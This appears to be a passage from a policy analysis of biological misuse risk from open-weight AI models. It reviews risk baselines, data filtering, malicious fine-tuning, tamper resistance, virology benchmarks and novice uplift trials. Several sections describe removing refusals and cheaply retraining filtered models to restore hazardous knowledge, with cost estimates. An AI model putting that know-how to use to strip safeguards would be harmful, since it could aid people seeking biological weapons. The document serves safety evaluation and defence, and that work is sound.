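No step was larger than 3.6 points, but together they added up to 9.4. The series began below o3 (147.3) and ended above GPT-5 (150.0), whose reasoning version OpenAI had treated as High capability in biology. This shows how far a few modest releases can move the baseline in eleven months, although a higher general score does not prove that Kimi K2.6 was better than GPT-5 at biology.

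Measurement error makes the problem worse. Epoch AI's confidence intervals for these five models are about 9 to 11 points wide, so the difference between each model and the next was much smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. A developer that asked only whether its model was clearly better than the last one might have answered no every time.

A defender of marginal analysis could reply that it should compare risk instead of scores, but testers cannot measure risk directly. If novices fail at a task until the score reaches 70 and then usually succeed, the step from 66 to 70 adds a great deal of risk, and an analysis that could measure that risk would reject the fifth release.

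 But they have scores, and nobody knows exactly where on the scale the danger begins.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, as OpenAI does by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. If the developers in the example all measured from the original 50 points, the third model would add 12 points, and its developer would withhold it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) notes that a moving baseline can allow "risk creep", while a fixed one may hold back careful developers when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. In the example, if a less careful company publishes a model with a score of 62, withholding the third model achieves little. The Forum considers the choice between the two baselines an open question.

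### Four months behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months and 7 points. NTIA had recommended that the US government track this lag, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

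The lag between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it varies a good deal around the average. Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that scored slightly higher, and more than eight months after GPT-5, which it narrowly beat.

Other estimates suggest that four months may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports a gap of roughly three to seven months on Epoch AI's index since DeepSeek released R1, but cautions that the index uses simple, standardised test conditions, without the coding tools that people use with these models. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture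 assembly. None of these figures is specific to biology.

Even a rough figure matters for the choice of baseline. If open models usually trail closed ones, a developer that compares its open model with the best closed model, ignoring safeguards, will nearly always find that its own model adds nothing. This would be true even after open models became dangerous, so the comparison can hardly ever stop a release.

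Once one developer publishes the equivalent of a high-risk hosted model, the marginal-risk argument will support every later release at that level. Governments and companies can still use the months before that happens to improve defences. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in protecting society against biological threats, and for research into models that are harder to retrain for harm.

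The lag results partly from developers' decisions to release their weights, and it would grow if the leading open developers became more cautious. It therefore does not prove that someone else will publish an equal model if a developer holds back.

### Which findings supported which releases?

| Open-weight release | Published marginal finding | Published absolute finding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | No significant uplift over the internet | None |
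| Llama 4, April 2025 | None for biology | None for biology |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Little or no gain over other open models on most tests | Below High capability after malicious fine-tuning |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Similar to open models of its size and weaker than larger ones | Rated "moderate or lower" |

The companies relied more on absolute findings for ChatGPT Agent and Muse Spark. Both are hosted models, which the companies could release with safeguards even after a worrying result. An open-weight developer usually can't do that, so it has more reason to argue that its model adds little to what is already public.

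Meta gave Muse Glimmer a risk rating, but the reasons it published were mostly comparisons with other open models. OpenAI made a fuller case for gpt-oss, as Wallace and colleagues based their conclusion on both the model's absolute ability and its ability relative to other open models. If OpenAI was wrong to place gpt-oss below High, releasing it would still be partly defensible because rival models did about as well on most of the tests. That defence is weakest on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss clearly beat them.

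Showing that a model adds little is therefore enough only if the model is also comfortably below a limit that does not move with each release. Meta's 2026 framework has the beginnings of such a limit. Any model likely to match one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards counts as "Frontier AI" and is subject to the framework. Meta has found this of Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer fell short of Muse Spark, but a later open-weight model that matched it would need a full assessment, whatever rivals had already released.

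## Can release-time tests account for capabilities added later?

A fixed limit on what an open-weight model can do is useful only if the model stays below it after release. People can train the downloaded weights further, and the software, data and other models they use alongside the weights keep improving. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the tools and training methods it had in the summer of 2025, and someone using the same weights in 2028 will probably have better ones.

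Tse and colleagues make the same objection to marginal-risk comparisons, which can show that a model adds little risk on the day of its release but not how much harm it could do later. Their example is DeepSeek-R1. If users can get past a model's refusals, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and additional training can weaken the refusals further.

### Five ways to add ability

**Further training** changes the weights themselves. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning tested this, but only up to a set budget and level of expertise. It did not cover METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights. Such a company might have a laboratory, its own experimental data and good commercial reasons to make the model better at practical biology. An attacker with far less money could then start from the company's model. The company might not test its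 version for misuse.

**New tools and software**, such as web browsers, programs that keep track of a long task, and specialised scientific software, can help a model without changing its weights. On OpenAI's hacking tests, most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues saw it waste time on slow commands, mishandle its tools and give up too early on promising approaches. Better software could prevent some of these errors.

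**More computing at run time** lets a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated, based on gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking challenges, that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, because a computer can check each attempt. In biology, repeated attempts are less useful unless the user can recognise the right answer or has the means to test many wrong ones.

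**Combining models** lets one make up for another's weaknesses. Even if OpenAI had measured how much gpt-oss gained from the best partner model available in 2025, the result would have become outdated when a better partner appeared.

**Restoring knowledge** means giving a model hazardous material that its developer left out of the training data. A user can train the model on that material or simply include the relevant documents in its input.

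| Route | Meta's Llama 3 uplift study | OpenAI's gpt-oss biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Not reported | Yes, with a fairly small set of training material |
| Tools and software | Web search, a PDF reader, Python, Wolfram Alpha and a library of papers | A web browser, but no elaborate agent software |
| More computing at run time | Not reported | The highest reasoning setting, and repeated answers on one test |
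| Combination with other models | Not reported | No |
| Restored knowledge | No retraining reported, but the library supplied relevant papers | Only indirectly, through a comparison with o4-mini |

OpenAI examined further training much more thoroughly than Meta did. Meta gave its model a wider range of tools, but they dated from 2024, so its result does not show what Llama 3.1 could do with current agent software.

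### What happened when OpenAI halved the biology data?

OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two models scored about the same on biology with their refusals removed. Wallace and colleagues took this as a sign that an attacker might not improve gpt-oss much in a short time by restoring the missing text. The similar scores also mean that halving the data was not much of a safeguard.

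Another possible explanation for the matching scores is that halving the biology text removes few important facts, because those facts appear in many documents. Suppose each doubling of the text adds two points to a test score. Halving it would then lower the score by two points, which would be hard to notice when the confidence intervals are several points wide. Removing 99% of the text would be like halving it between six and seven times, and would lower the score by about 13 points. OpenAI's result therefore does not rule out a large effect from thorough filtering.

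The comparison was also between two different models, so it could not isolate the effect of removing biology data. With all the data, gpt-oss might have beaten o4-mini by five points, in which case the removal lowered its score by five points even though the two models' scores matched. To find out, OpenAI would have had to do a second training run with the full datasets.

Finally, the result may not apply to the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed altogether. OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, an older model, so o4-mini may well have lacked the same documents.

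### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a kind of controlled experiment that OpenAI did not. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch several times, including text about biological threats in some runs and leaving it out of others.

The researchers first searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strict version of their filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage, and those classified as harmless were kept. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

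O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they made two stricter versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other never showed the model the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

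The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the missing subjects. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to such retraining.

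Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the best of the safeguards added later. A company that adapted a filtered model to its legal documents would therefore be unlikely to restore dangerous biology knowledge by accident. METR's biology start-up might, because its data could cover some of the missing subjects.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its processing of dangerous subjects. It largely prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no defence worked when the researchers combined further training with supplied text. They point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person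 could find it too, so the model may add little. That is true of plain facts, but a novice might still need the model to explain a paper or connect it with others.

O'Brien and colleagues qualify the 10,000-step figure by acknowledging that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get, noting that the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. Truly hazardous material might take more expertise to assemble, but nobody yet knows how much material an attacker would need.

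The experiment also used weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions right. They tested knowledge but not laboratory troubleshooting. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by then, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked.

### BioRiskEval

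Filtering did worse in a study of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences rather than text. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data to make the model poor at working with them. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) created a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how well this safeguard held.

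Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on a set of viruses, then tested how well it could predict the sequence of a related virus they had held back, much as a language model predicts the next word. When the held-back species belonged to the same genus (a group of closely related species) as the training viruses, 50 training steps were enough for the model to predict its sequence about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. This took less than an hour on one data-centre chip.

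Holding back a whole genus made the task much harder. In one case, 1,000 steps reduced the model's average uncertainty by about 20%, but it remained higher than on the harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect viruses. They compared its ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. After 2,000 training steps, which took about 29 hours on one chip, the average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164. This was close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered these viruses out of its training data.

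The researchers got almost the same score, 0.159, without retraining Evo 2, by fitting a simple statistical model to its internal activity. They concluded that Evo 2 already contained some of the knowledge before retraining. Their own control weakens this conclusion, because Evo 2 did only about 53% better than a small Llama model that was tested the same way and had no training on DNA sequences. That implies a Llama score of roughly 0.10, so about two-thirds of Evo 2's score may reflect patterns that a model without DNA training can also pick up.

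A correlation of 0.164 is also very low, and means the model's ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the measured ranking. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, calls a correlation of around 0.2 "far too low for reliable malicious use". The researchers predicted the severity of infections better, with a correlation of up to 0.46, but had data for only one type of virus. Their results show that someone can bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one, though the unfiltered model also did poorly on the mutation test.

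### Why did the two studies reach different conclusions?

Part of the difference is in how the researchers describe similar amounts of computing. A later estimate put a single full training attack by O'Brien and colleagues at roughly 10 chip-hours. Wei and colleagues used nearly three times as many, on a slightly older chip, to improve Evo 2's mutation predictions. O'Brien and colleagues call their models resistant because earlier safeguards failed much sooner, whereas Wei and colleagues call recovery cheap because an attacker could easily afford it. The number of training steps is a poor measure of computing because the amount of data per step can vary widely.

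DNA models and language models also learn different things. Closely related viruses have similar DNA, so training a DNA model on one species helps it predict another. Written facts have less in common, and a language model that learns one laboratory technique will not automatically know another. Training data is also easier to get for a DNA model, because public databases already hold many viral sequences, while someone has to find and select useful text about biological threats.

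An experiment by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) supports this explanation. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at viral tasks but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The decline on viral tasks grew with model size. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements of viral mutations by 0.12.

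Training on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. This was more expensive for larger models, but computing for the largest still cost only $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding the proteins, since most of the data is public. They also found that leaving out some viral families did little harm to predictions for others. A model therefore seems to need data on the particular family, so restricting access to the most dangerous data might protect better than filtering alone.

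Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. They treat 10,000 training steps as enough to restore the knowledge, whereas *Deep Ignorance* presents its models as resisting that much training. The true cost could be several times higher and still be far below the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. For a language model, the cost of suitable text is therefore a much better reason to trust filtering than the cost of computing.

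### Can language models operate biological tools?

Models like Evo 2 are hard for novices to use because they take sequences as input, produce numbers or more sequences, and often need programming skills to run. A language model that could choose and operate them for a user would remove some of that difficulty. It could also become more useful whenever someone published a better tool, even if its own weights didn't change.

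*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at RAND of seven leading language models, some hosted and some open-weight. The models ran as agents, meaning that software let them browse the web, run programs and work through a task in stages.

The agents were good at identifying which tool performs a given function, with many scoring around 80%. All seven did worse when they had to choose a tool for a realistic design project. Refusals explain some of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse.

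Lee and colleagues then gave the agents simple tasks with two tools, one that designs proteins and one that predicts how viruses might escape immunity. The agents could operate both tools, but most did so inconsistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to know what to tell an agent.

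These results show a route that OpenAI's main biology tests for gpt-oss largely missed, since those tests used written questions and a browser. The results do not show that an agent could design a weapon. Better general software might fix errors in handling data without any new biological knowledge.

Hosted models often refused RAND's riskier tasks, or their companies' filters blocked them. An open-weight model with its refusals removed could therefore be more useful for these tasks than a stronger hosted model that does not complete them.

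### Leaving a safety margin

One remedy is to publish a model only if its worst-case score is well below the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70 and a model scores 60 after malicious fine-tuning. The 10-point margin is large enough if similar models have gained about 5 points from better tools in the two years after release, but too small if some have gained 15.

The developer therefore needs to know how much earlier models gained. The gpt-oss study offers a few examples, but the gains vary widely. The additional methods OpenAI tried barely raised the hacking scores, while malicious fine-tuning took the model from far below the experts to above them on the long-form biology questions. No single margin would suit both, and a margin based on a few weeks of work would not cover tools that did not yet exist.

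Neither Meta nor OpenAI has published a numerical margin for biology. Any margin for gpt-oss was probably small, since the model was not far behind o3, which was close to OpenAI's High capability threshold.

### Testing again after release

Tse and colleagues propose triggers for re-evaluation, so that a developer's responsibility continues after release. They would also scale the effort to how the model compares with the best hosted models. One that surpassed them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one that only equalled them would need standard tests and shared safety guidance. Sensible triggers might include a popular retrained version, a large improvement in agent software, or a new biological tool that language models can operate.

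Because the original file stays the same, retests can isolate the effect of new tools. If a model scores 30% with 2025 software and 41% on the same test with 2027 software, the new software probably accounts for the 11-point gain. Such results would also give developers the figures they need to set safety margins.

A retest has to include the new tools or training. When Reflection measured how often gpt-oss-120b refused biological requests in 2026, it tested the model's ordinary behaviour, which shows little about what someone could add to it. Repeating OpenAI's study properly would require another round of malicious fine-tuning, which few outside groups have the money or data to do. Testers would also need new questions, because people may have trained later versions on the old ones.

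Nobody can test every version that users create, either. Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems in areas that include monitoring released models and their descendants, and they report that little research exists on safety tools made for open-weight models.

### Making models harder to retrain

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make dangerous abilities hard to add or restore. Most methods that developers apply after the main training have failed quickly, so recent work has focused on what the model learns during the main training.

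In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions without getting noticeably worse at other subjects.

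The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned about medicine, not how much further training it would take to teach it the subject. When Rathi and Radford tried to restore the medical knowledge by further training, filtering was about 10 times as resistant as a leading unlearning method, which tries to make a finished model forget. That is a real improvement, but the unlearning method was itself weak. Their models were also much smaller than gpt-oss, so the result may not apply to it.

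Teaching a model false information has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately incorrect documents about biological threats to the training data, expecting them to strengthen the filter. The documents gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess more answers correctly.

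*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a training method meant to keep dangerous knowledge in separate parts of the model, which a developer can remove. In tests on virology and other sensitive subjects, removing a part disabled the ability it held and left the others intact, much as filtering the training data would have. Further training restored the removed ability less easily than it did after unlearning. A developer could publish the reduced model and give trusted researchers access to the complete one.

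This design could also improve testing before release. With ordinary filtering, a developer has to train a second model to find out what the missing data would add, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss. If the parts were removable, the developer could test both the complete model and the reduced one, then measure how much of the difference further training restores. The complete model's score would be a useful estimate of what someone might recover, though better tools or new biological data could still raise the published model's score above that.

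## Do test scores and written attack plans predict success in a laboratory?

Nearly every evaluation described so far scores written or computed output, such as the attack plans in Meta's tests or the answers to OpenAI's questions, and the developer infers from the scores how useful the model would be in a laboratory. Hardly anyone had checked that inference before 2026, because laboratory studies are slow and expensive, and the few that existed were very small or very short.

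### What the developers' tests left out

In their June 2025 review of eight developers for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), parts of LAB-Bench (which includes ProtocolQA), and parts of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. All but the VCT were largely saturated, meaning that the leading models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure much further improvement. Models mostly scored below human experts on public biology benchmarks in early 2023, but clearly above them two years later.

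A benchmark that every new model passes can no longer be used to rule out risk. Ho and Berg called a high score "highly ambiguous" because benchmarks nearly always leave out the complications of real work. ProtocolQA, for instance, uses published protocols, so an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg also thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz.

They could say little about the quality of the other tests because developers described them in so little detail. In Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a weapon, for example, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic expressed its threshold for significant additional risk as a multiple of that score. If the threshold was a fivefold improvement, a group would have to score 125%, and Anthropic had not explained whether scores could go above 100%.

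The tests also barely covered physical obstacles, such as learning hands-on skills and getting access to a laboratory. Planning studies like Meta's have the same gap because nobody carries out the plans, so a team could write an excellent plan that it couldn't execute. These studies could also miss ways a model would help, since a model that doesn't improve a plan might still be useful when an experiment fails.

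Ho and Berg did not think these objections were decisive, because many people already have access to laboratories and expert virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. They concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs build a weapon. But the tests could not rule it out, so they thought Anthropic was largely right to add precautions to Claude Opus 4.

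### The Virology Capabilities Test

Ho and Berg thought the VCT was the most informative of the three common benchmarks because its 322 questions target practical know-how. In results the test's creators published in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, compared with an average of 22.1% for virologists, and outscored 94% of them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that by May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists. The best open-weight score in Reflection's tests is in the same range.

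The marking scheme makes these gaps look larger than they are, because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each correctly 80% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.8⁷, or 21%. A model that is right about 90% of statements would score 48%. So a model can double an expert's score by being somewhat more accurate on each statement, and an expert who scores 22% can still judge most statements correctly.

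The VCT's creators were surprised that a language model could do so well on knowledge that supposedly comes from experience. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested that people may call this knowledge tacit because they, unlike a language model, can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of practice to connect them. If he is right, the VCT measures a real part of laboratory skill, the know-how that someone could write down but usually hasn't. It does not measure whether a person can keep a sample free of contamination.

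### Novices at a computer

Novices who use a high-scoring model do not necessarily score highly themselves. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave tasks from eight sets, including the VCT, to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models, among them o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

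With the models, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, which put them above the expert average. Novices with models also beat the experts on the human pathogens test, by 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower than them on the molecular biology test, by 25.3% to 32.5%. The best model working alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, so a novice who copied its answers would have done almost twice as well.

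Zhang and colleagues measured a large effect, but part of it comes from the choice of questions. The VCT's questions are meant to be hard to answer by searching the internet, so a group with only a search engine was bound to do badly. Real laboratory work also includes many problems that people can solve with a search engine or a video. In the one set of tasks where models did not help, both groups had a published paper that covered the central method. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals make that result less certain, but it suggests that models add less when people already have the right document.

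The samples were also small. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and programming skills, did the coding tasks. Some participants had experience in evaluating or prompting language models, so they may have been better at using the models than most novices.

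Scale AI kept the study entirely digital to limit the harm it could do, so no participant had to make anything work in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues called it an urgent open question whether the results would transfer to a physical laboratory.

### Novices at a laboratory bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this question with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which was published in the same month. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

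Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. One group of 76 had internet access with all AI tools blocked. The other group, of 77, had internet access and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous exchanges. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

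The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer | Laboratory |
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for a task | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
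| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Main result, internet only | About 5% of answers correct | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Main result, with models | Over 17% of answers correct | 5.2% completed the core tasks |

Both groups of researchers used models from the same few months, so a difference in the models is unlikely to explain the contrast.

Other results from the trial were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the final one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the group with models got that far.

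The difference in success rates for growing cells still calls for caution because it falls just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It becomes significant (P = 0.025) if the analysis leaves out people who missed too many sessions. But Hong and colleagues compared success rates on several tasks, and a Bonferroni correction for four tasks, of the kind OpenAI applied to its GPT-4 study, would require a P value below 0.0125.

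### Between no effect and a doubling

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to the results of all five tasks after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

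The interval includes a reduction of a quarter in the chance of success, no difference (a value of 1) and a doubling (a value of 2). If 10 in 100 novices would succeed at a task with only the internet, the best estimate is that 14 would succeed with a language model, but the data are compatible with anything from about 7 to 26. Under the statistical model, the probability of at least some improvement is 85.5%. The trial therefore shows neither that language models did not help nor that they helped by 40%.

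The trial makes very large effects unlikely. If mid-2025 models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at ordinary laboratory tasks, the results would almost certainly have been different.

The trial's weakness was its small number of successes. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants completed them. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

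The trial used models from mid-2025. It began with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate worst-case risk, and that newer biology software and better interfaces could change the result. None of the models had open weights, but the trial is still relevant to gpt-oss because OpenAI had found that a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was no better at biology than o3. That version probably would not have helped these novices much more than the models they had. Several open-weight models released in 2026 score higher on the VCT than o3 did, so the trial is a much weaker guide to their risks.

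The set-up could have biased the result in either direction. Participants' work was easier than an attacker's in that they had a working laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, find premises or avoid attention, and never had to join the tasks into a single project. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, had only four hours of training in using language models, and had eight weeks to work, while an attacker could take longer.

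### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

How much newer models would help depends on why the novices failed. A more accurate model could make a large difference if the advice was wrong, but better advice would not have helped them much if they failed because they lacked manual skill.

Hong and colleagues found signs of both. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques performed. The models also often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for the DNA task, errors that a trained biologist might have noticed. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

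In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out where the DNA task had gone wrong. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans point out in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

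| Participants with language models | Number |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials for the DNA task | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 went into their last attempt with a plan that could not work. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. The other 17 people with a workable plan failed, so hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle.

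The recount also suggests that some of the trouble starts with the models' advice, before novices reach the bench. Hong and colleagues had chosen these models partly for their benchmark scores, including on a benchmark about this kind of DNA assembly, but the models still gave novices bad advice on it. Benchmark questions are usually well worded and complete, while a novice's question may leave out something essential. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than newer ones, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. They expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but so far they have tested only the advice, not whether novices can use it.

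### How much does tacit knowledge matter?

This disagreement stems from an older one about tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the need for it is a serious barrier. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, she writes, yet people still learn biology much as they learn surgery or plumbing, by failing repeatedly beside someone more experienced. A student can need more than 50 attempts even to move small amounts of liquid accurately. If execution is the hard part, a model that finds and explains instructions removes only the easier obstacle.

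Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply for SecureBio that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They distinguish muscle memory, expert judgement that can be put into words, and know-how spread across a team. People learn basic manual techniques within days with supervision and within weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. About 131,500 people received degrees in biology and related sciences in the United States in 2022. Jia and colleagues conclude that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence, since they believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

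The trial partly supports both sides. Growing cells was thought to depend on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it without a teacher, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. That supports SecureBio's view of individual skills. But after 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, roughly 94% of the participants had not completed the core tasks. Evidently, being able to learn each skill in a few weeks does not mean being able to complete a sequence that needs all of them.

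In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than SecureBio. They argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. They cite the precedent of a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also held long dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and report that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

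The dialogues are useful evidence of what Llama 3.1 could explain, which Meta had not published, but much weaker evidence of what it would enable people to do. They cannot measure uplift because there was no control group using only the internet, and nobody tried to follow the instructions in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey could also judge whether an answer was accurate, which many of the novices in the trial could not. Their historical example has a similar weakness, because one person's success does not show how many others tried and failed. It does show that determination and written sources can sometimes be enough.

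Their finding is about absolute ability, so it is compatible with Meta's. Llama 3.1 may have been able to describe the whole process and still have added little to the plans of people who had a search engine and six hours.

### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence at the end of 2024 and concluded that existing language models posed no immediate biological risk. It argued that finding information is only an early stage of an attack. An attacker also has to obtain materials, produce something that works and release it, and no study had connected better information to success at those later stages. By some estimates, only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials.

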